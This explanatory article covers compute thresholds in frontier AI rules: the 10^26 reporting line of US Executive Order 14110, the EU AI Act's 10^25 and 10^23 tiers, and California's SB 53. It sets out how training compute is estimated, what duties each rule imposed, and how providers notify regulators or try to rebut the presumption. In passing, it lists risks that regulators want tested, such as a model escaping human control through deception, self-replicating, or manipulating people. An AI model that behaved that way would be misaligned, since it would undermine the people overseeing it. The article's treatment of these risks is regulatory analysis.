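# Compute thresholds in frontier AI rules: the US executive order, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

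## What is a compute threshold, and why put one in law?

A compute threshold is a legal line that separates AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models above the line have duties that other developers do not. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, set one at 10^26 in 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The AI Act and SB 53 are in force as of December 2026. Since all three used the same kind of measurement, and the order and SB 53 used the same number, the measurement alone cannot explain why only the order was revoked.

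### Operations, and operations per second

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or parts of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

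FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, partly because the plural of the first is written "FLOPs" and the second is written "FLOPS". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations.

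A data centre's speed alone does not show whether a model has crossed a training threshold, because the total compute also depends on how long the machines spent training that model. Executive Order 14110 used both measures. It asked for reports on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute and on computing clusters above a certain speed.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

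The quicker method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its guess (one multiplication and one addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

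6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American ones. The rule of thumb needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, Epoch AI counts only the active part, as it explains in *Estimation*, its guide to how it fills its public database of models.

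The other method starts from the machines. The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, gives the formula:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, and Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the Commission's figure of 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100, and a utilisation of 40%:

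100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Such a cluster reaches 10^25 operations in just under three days and 10^26 in about 29. Meta used a smaller cluster of 16,384 H100s and measured 400 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations takes about 67 days. It would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold on the eighteenth day and would need almost six months to reach 10^26.

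Developers have all these figures, and the Commission expects them to estimate their compute to within 30%. Outsiders have much less information. When a company publishes neither the size of its model nor the hardware it used, Epoch AI works from secondhand reports or test scores. Its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, have a stated error of up to 31 times in either direction. The European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten, so an estimate that uncertain cannot show which of them a model has passed.

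A compute threshold must also specify which computation counts. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run on general text, after which developers refine the model with further training (fine-tuning). Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and that developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The EU chose a cumulative count, which includes fine-tuning and the making of artificial training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, works within the Act's wording and recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. It also notes that a separate pre-training phase now accounts for a smaller share of capability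 gains. The choice of what to count matters most for a model just under the threshold after pre-training, because including later work can put it over.

### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Regulators wanted to find the models that might do serious harm, and nobody can read that off a model directly. Compute serves as a stand-in for capability and risk, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the practice. The case for the stand-in rests on scaling laws, regular relations between the compute that goes into a model and how well it performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the work that established the idea for language models, performance means "loss", the size of the model's error in predicting text. If developers divide their compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the loss falls as a power of compute:

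loss ∝ compute^(−0.054)

Ten times the compute thus cuts the loss by about 12%. The gain is modest but regular, and developers plan around it. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained a series of small ones on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted curves to their results, along with some from its older Llama 2 models. It used the curves to forecast how the large model, with 3,800 times the largest of those budgets, would score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low.

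That is good evidence for one company's way of building models, but a law has to compare companies that build them differently. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts test scores less well across such companies, though the two are still correlated. The link between what a model can do and how much harm it might cause is weaker still, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

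Compute has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack. Developers must reserve chips and money well ahead, so they know roughly how large a run will be before it starts. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and by then a thief could already have stolen it. A count of operations also gives a company more legal certainty than a judgement about capability, on which two competent evaluators may differ. Outsiders can check the count too, at least in principle, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold, with the same training methods, gets a weaker model.

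Training runs large enough to cross the thresholds are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments, and assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they called "rather optimistic". At the 40% utilisation used in the example above, the same price gives about $125 million for the larger run. On either figure, a university group or a start-up with modest funds stays outside the rule without having to apply for an exemption. The Commission's annex includes an example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

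However, the protection for small developers weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the cost of reaching any fixed threshold will fall by 90% in about seven years.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, whose argument has shaped most of the later discussion, say that a regulator should attach light duties to a crude measure such as compute and keep the heavy ones for a measure that tracks risk better. They reason that easy measures tend to track risk poorly, while better ones tend to be slow, expensive or open to dispute. A company whose model crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to tell the government about the model and examine it closely, and the results should decide which safeguards the company needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's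 parameters from theft, can start at the threshold, provided that the company may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

Other fields also use simple measures to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it poses to society. A platform can meet this threshold without being harmful.

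A compute threshold used as a first filter deals better with harmless models it catches than with dangerous ones it misses. If it catches a harmless model, closer study corrects the mistake after some extra paperwork and testing. If it misses a dangerous one, no study follows and the mistake goes unnoticed, unless the law has another way to cover the model. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. Without such a provision, the threshold has to be low enough to catch the models that matter, which means catching more harmless ones too.

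Even writers unenthusiastic about compute thresholds tend to accept them in this limited role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, concluded that if legislators used training compute at all, it might work best as an inexpensive first screen. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny and recommends a procedure for updating it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found compute a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but no substitute for rules on what happens once a model is in use.

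### Trigger and duty

All of this depends on separating a rule's trigger, which determines the models or companies it covers, from its duty, which is what those companies must then do. Heim and Koessler treat which metric to use, where to set the threshold and what to require above it as separate questions, although the answers affect one another. For instance, they think the threshold should be higher when the requirements are stricter.

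US measures have attached very different duties to the same threshold of 10^26. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used it to decide who had to report to the federal government. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, a bill with much stricter duties and an added condition that the computing cost more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which is now in force and uses the same threshold but relies mainly on transparency. The end of a duty is not evidence that its threshold was badly chosen, and a duty can still be worth having after its threshold goes out of date.

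A trigger may also combine compute with another criterion, such as revenue. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so two companies with equally large models can have different obligations.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was dated 30 October 2023 and lasted less than fifteen months. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which aims to expand voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out licensing and any requirement for approval before release.

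| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting line at 10^26 operations |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act, with its line at 10^25 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2024 | The US Commerce Department proposes a rule to carry out the order's reporting duty |
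| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 18 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its guidelines, including how to count compute |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
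| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins |
| December 2026 | The European and Californian thresholds are both in force |

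## What did Executive Order 14110 require above 10^26 operations?

Above 10^26 operations, Executive Order 14110 required companies to give the federal government information, but not to get a licence to train a model or permission to release it. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start collecting reports from the developers of the largest models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. Morrison Foerster's client note *The AI Executive Order* treats these as direct obligations on private companies. However, the order instructs the Secretary to "require" the reports, so companies did not have to report until the Commerce Department acted.

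### Who had to report, and what

The duty on developers applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards for users did not exempt a model from the definition.

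These companies had to report any current or planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour or find weak points in a system, and what they had done in response.

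The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim wording did not require a company to test its model for self-replication, so a company that had never done so had no result to report.

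The duty to report large computing clusters covered more parties than the duty on developers. It applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster, so it could cover a cloud provider that had never trained a model. Each report had to give the cluster's location and computing power.

### The three interim thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which a company planning a training run does not yet know. Section 4.2(b) provided a measurable trigger for reporting. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could change the thresholds without further action by Congress or the President, and the text did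 not limit the conditions to compute. Three interim thresholds applied until the Secretary defined the conditions. In September 2024, Commerce proposed keeping two of them and revising the third.

| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Unchanged, but handled in a separate survey |
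| Computing clusters | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | Peak speed above 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity", with networking above 300 Gbit/s |

All three thresholds covered integer operations, which use whole numbers, as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the rule by switching from one to the other.

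For models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, that much compute would cost about $70,000. A university group can afford that, so the biological threshold did not exempt small developers the way the general one did.

The biological threshold is also hard to reconcile with the order's definition, since a model trained mainly on genetic sequences has hardly been trained on "broad data". Morrison Foerster suggests that any model above either threshold must have counted as a dual-use foundation model, because the required disclosures concern only such models. The word "potential" in the disclosure duty allows an easier reading, in which compute is a first filter for models that might turn out to be dangerous.

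The cluster threshold was a speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations. The networking condition limited the duty to machines that could work together, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. Some press coverage confused total operations with operations per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, gave the reporting threshold for models as 10^26 calculations "each second", a million times the speed in the cluster threshold.

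The order did not specify which peak chip speed to use, so it was unclear at first how many chips made a reportable cluster. Morrison Foerster estimated about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, using a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the chip's peak speed by letting it skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the peak is 989 trillion, the figure the European Commission uses, and a reportable cluster needs about 101,000 chips. The 2024 proposal specified the peak without sparsity, so fewer clusters would have to be reported.

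A developer could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had about a sixth of the peak speed in the cluster threshold, but a long enough training run on it could have taken a model past 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just under the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under US export limits. The interim wording covered only clusters housed in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided the cluster threshold fairly easily by dividing its machines between two. The 2024 proposal dropped that condition.

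Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Under the interim test, a model had to both require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster that met the speed and networking conditions. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024.

### Why 10^26?

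Neither the order nor the later proposal explains the number. The best account comes from someone who attended a briefing on the order and told *Time* that an administration official said the threshold was set to miss current models and probably catch the next generation. Morrison Foerster quote the remark from *Time*, so it is third-hand, but it fits what outsiders knew about the models of October 2023.

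*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), published two days after the signing, reported that no model had yet used 10^26 operations. The nearest well-known model was OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable one open to the public. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gives a rumoured figure for it of about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 had used 3.14 × 10^23, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. The GPT-4 figure is weak evidence by itself because outside estimates for that model are so uncertain. If the true figure were more than five times higher, GPT-4 would have been over the threshold. The official's remark is better evidence that it was below.

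Understanding AI calls the number arbitrary, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. But there was a reason to set the threshold just above existing models. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, defended the same number in a 2024 letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. ABC News reported that Wiener argued it excluded models already tested for highly hazardous capabilities and known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm". On this view, the government wanted to be told about models beyond the scale people had experience with.

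Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, objected that curing cancer might take a model of that size. That would be a serious objection to a ban or a costly licence, but it is a weak one to section 4.2, which let a company train a model of any size as long as it told the government.

Accounts also differ over how much the research organisation RAND contributed to section 4. A hostile letter to RAND's Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), claimed that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the section. A RAND spokesperson had said that it gave only initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither account explains why the threshold was set at 10^26 operations.

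### A Korean War law as the legal basis

An executive order can compel private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to do so. For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, after the Korean War began, to give the president powers over industry for national defence. One provision lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence. An earlier order had passed this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau already used it to survey defence suppliers. The duty on cloud companies rested on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

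The bureau explained its reasoning when it proposed permanent reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, and the bureau expected them to need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign rivals. It said the government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone and secure enough to resist sabotage. The government also had to prepare for hostile states or terrorists using the models, which was the bureau's reason for requesting tests on biological weapons.

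The argument is strongest on supply and security. A test of whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen is harder to describe as a study of the defence industry, although the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster asked whether the disclosures fell within that definition but did not answer the question.

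The order's reliance on the Defense Production Act also limited what the public could learn, because the Act forbids the government to publish what companies report unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first request for information on 26 January 2024, at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarises the plan as covering models trained with a significant amount of computing power. Stanford HAI's tracker of the order's progress quotes Raimondo's broader description, that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model". The order itself was much narrower, because its thresholds excluded nearly every language model.

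The bureau issued the survey the same day to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, and they were required to answer. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. The Stanford HAI researchers more cautiously marked the requirement as "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. It was still marked that way in their last update, in June 2024.

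The January survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require ongoing reporting. The announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January survey a "pilot survey".

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After filing once, a company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. The duty would cover anyone located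 in the United States and any organisation formed under American law, including universities.

The questions would cover the order's three subjects, as well as other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The bureau listed this fourth subject among the things the order required, but section 4.2(a) does not include it.

The proposal also explained how to count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations, as is usual in the industry. "Training" would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The rule applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, but it did not state whether to add together separate runs on the same model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in later fine-tuning could not have told from the text whether it had done one run above the threshold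 or two below it.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. After the November election, lawyers at Covington & Burling described the rulemaking as still under way and expected the new administration to halt it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce never finalized the rule, and quarterly reporting never began.

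### Did any company report a run above the threshold?

In September 2024, few if any finished models had reached the 10^26 threshold. The bureau wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing research by Epoch AI, and ABC News reported that no publicly available model met it. But companies had to report before a model was finished, and ABC News added that some had probably started to build models above 10^26. If so, they should already have been reporting to the government. Some secondary accounts state that no model ever triggered the threshold, which may therefore be wrong.

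Companies certainly reported something. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (30 October 2024) states that developers had notified Commerce of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters "capable of such training". The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* repeats the statement almost word for word, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The officials were listing their own successes, but they had also received the reports.

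The statement includes no operation counts or company names. "Powerful models" could mean models above 10^26 operations, which the order covered, or any large model that a company chose to describe in its answers. The bureau surveyed companies because they were developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, so a reply does not show that a company had crossed a threshold. The estimate of zero to 15 companies does not show that any had crossed one either, because it combines models with clusters and its range starts at zero.

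The interim wording leaves some doubt about what triggered the reporting duty. The threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a strict reading a company that was only planning such a model did not have to report. That reading would make the duty to report planned training almost useless, and the bureau did not follow it. It sent the survey to companies that were still planning models.

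The public evidence therefore does not establish that the threshold was never triggered. Companies reported planned training to Commerce before the order ended, but no public document shows whether any run planned or under way at the time exceeded 10^26 operations. Later estimates of training compute can show which runs probably exceeded the threshold, but not what developers told the government. That information is in the companies' reports, which the Defense Production Act keeps confidential.

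## What follows in the EU when a model passes 10^25 FLOP?

The European threshold carries heavier duties than the American one did. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, much as companies had to notify the US Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110. The company must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The AI Act calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Passing the threshold creates a legal presumption that a model belongs in this category, which the company may try to rebut. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model that used less compute.

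Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the rules apply to "providers". A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. American and Chinese companies are also providers if they supply the EU market, and they must appoint a representative in the Union before doing so.

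### The lower tier, above 10^23

The 10^25 threshold applies only to "general-purpose" models. The Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard for a company to check its own model against. The Commission therefore added an indicative criterion in its July 2025 guidelines. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt.

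The Commission allows exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, forecasts the weather or plays chess is not general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. A model below 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. By the same reasoning, a model that only forecasts the weather would stay outside the systemic-risk rules even if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

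The Commission chose 10^23 as roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, because a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The match is loose, because on the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Many models of that size will therefore fall below the threshold. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that the examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act was meant for.

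Providers in this lower tier mainly have disclosure duties. They must write technical documentation for companies that build on the model and for regulators who ask for it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The systemic-risk duties apply in addition to these.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
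|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model also generates language, images or video | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Source of the figure | Commission guidelines, which do not bind providers | Article 51 of the Act |
| Effect of passing it | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the Commission |
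| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | The same, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Free, open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties, on certain conditions | No such exemption |

### Article 51: capability, presumption and designation

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model "shall be presumed" to have them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has this original wording.

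The definition compares models with one another, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Commission acknowledges this in its guidelines, saying it has no fixed level of capability in mind. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. A model just above the threshold might have ranked among the most advanced when Parliament adopted the Act in 2024, while one trained with the same compute today might be far behind the leaders. The presumption would cover both, but the newer model's provider would have a better chance of rebutting it.

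A company whose model falls just below the threshold may have the duties of the top tier but no duty to notify the Commission. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models in the world. On the wording of Article 51, the model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's view is that the duties apply from the moment a model has them. But the Commission also writes that, until it specifies other benchmarks, only passing 10^25 FLOP, or a related compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, can trigger the duty to notify. In practice, the Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it.

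### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can open a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise it on the Act. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in full:

- the number of parameters;
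- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- the compute used for training, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
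- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight its criteria. Compute is only one of them, and the last two concern how many people use the model rather than how capable it is. A model of ordinary ability trained with little compute could therefore be a candidate for the top tier if thousands of European businesses relied on it. The recital that explains Article 51 supports this reading, since it treats high-impact capabilities and a significant impact through reach as alternatives. Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about only one criterion, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment before placing the model in the top tier.

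This power helps with a dangerous model below the threshold only if the Commission or the panel notices the model, whereas a provider above 10^25 FLOP must itself notify the Commission.

A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

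### Article 52: one provider's notice and rebuttal

A company that plans to train a language model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe must notify the Commission under Article 52. It must do so "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. This company knows from its plan that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so its two weeks start when it makes the plan.

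Counting the two weeks from the plan, rather than from the crossing, matters because the notice could otherwise arrive after training had ended. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, at 40% utilisation, would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of this run and finish in under twelve days.

The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company worked it out. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold doesn't have to send a notice, but it must keep tracking its compute while it develops the model, because later training counts too.

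With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The guidelines set out one clear way to rebut the presumption, which is for the company to try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It should submit the model's benchmark results, or a forecast of them (for example, from scaling laws) if training has not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It will also look at how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so this company, at four times the threshold, would have a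 harder case than a competitor at 1.1 × 10^25. The evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so a few disappointing test scores would probably not be enough.

The Commission rejects the argument that safeguards make a model harmless. Even if a company trains its model to refuse questions about weapons and filters its answers, the Commission considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing. The safeguards count towards meeting the company's duties but do not release it from them. Executive Order 14110 similarly included models with user safeguards in its definition. This makes sense for a first filter, because the regulator can judge whether safeguards work only if it can examine the model.

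A company could also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines allow this argument but give no example of a version that would succeed. A company might start by showing that only a few customers will ever use the model. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or security, and a small number of users can cause those.

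If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send the company a draft of the decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The final decision must give reasons. The guidelines state how the Commission reads the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to rest on wrong information, and the Commission may still designate the model later under Annex XIII. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a company might have to do much of the work it argues it should not have to do. This discourages weak rebuttals, but it also makes a rebuttal less useful to a company with a good case.

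If the Commission discovers a model above the threshold that the provider did not report, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full, adds four duties to those of the lower tier.

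The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Unlike the interim wording of Executive Order 14110, the Act requires the provider to run and document these tests.

The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from developing, releasing or using the model. It must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

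Article 55 does not require the Commission's approval before release, but the duties start before release and continue after it. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and treats everything the provider later makes from that run as the same model. The provider must keep assessing risks as the model is updated and used, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions.

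Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave providers unsure how much they must do. Article 55 lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists. Providers who do not follow an approved code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these covers only models with systemic risk and turns the four duties into ten commitments.

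A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework describing how it will assess systemic risks and when it will regard them as unacceptable. It examines each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three closely match the examples in Executive Order 14110. The company then reports to the AI Office on the model, its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, normally by the time of release.

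The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days after the company learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

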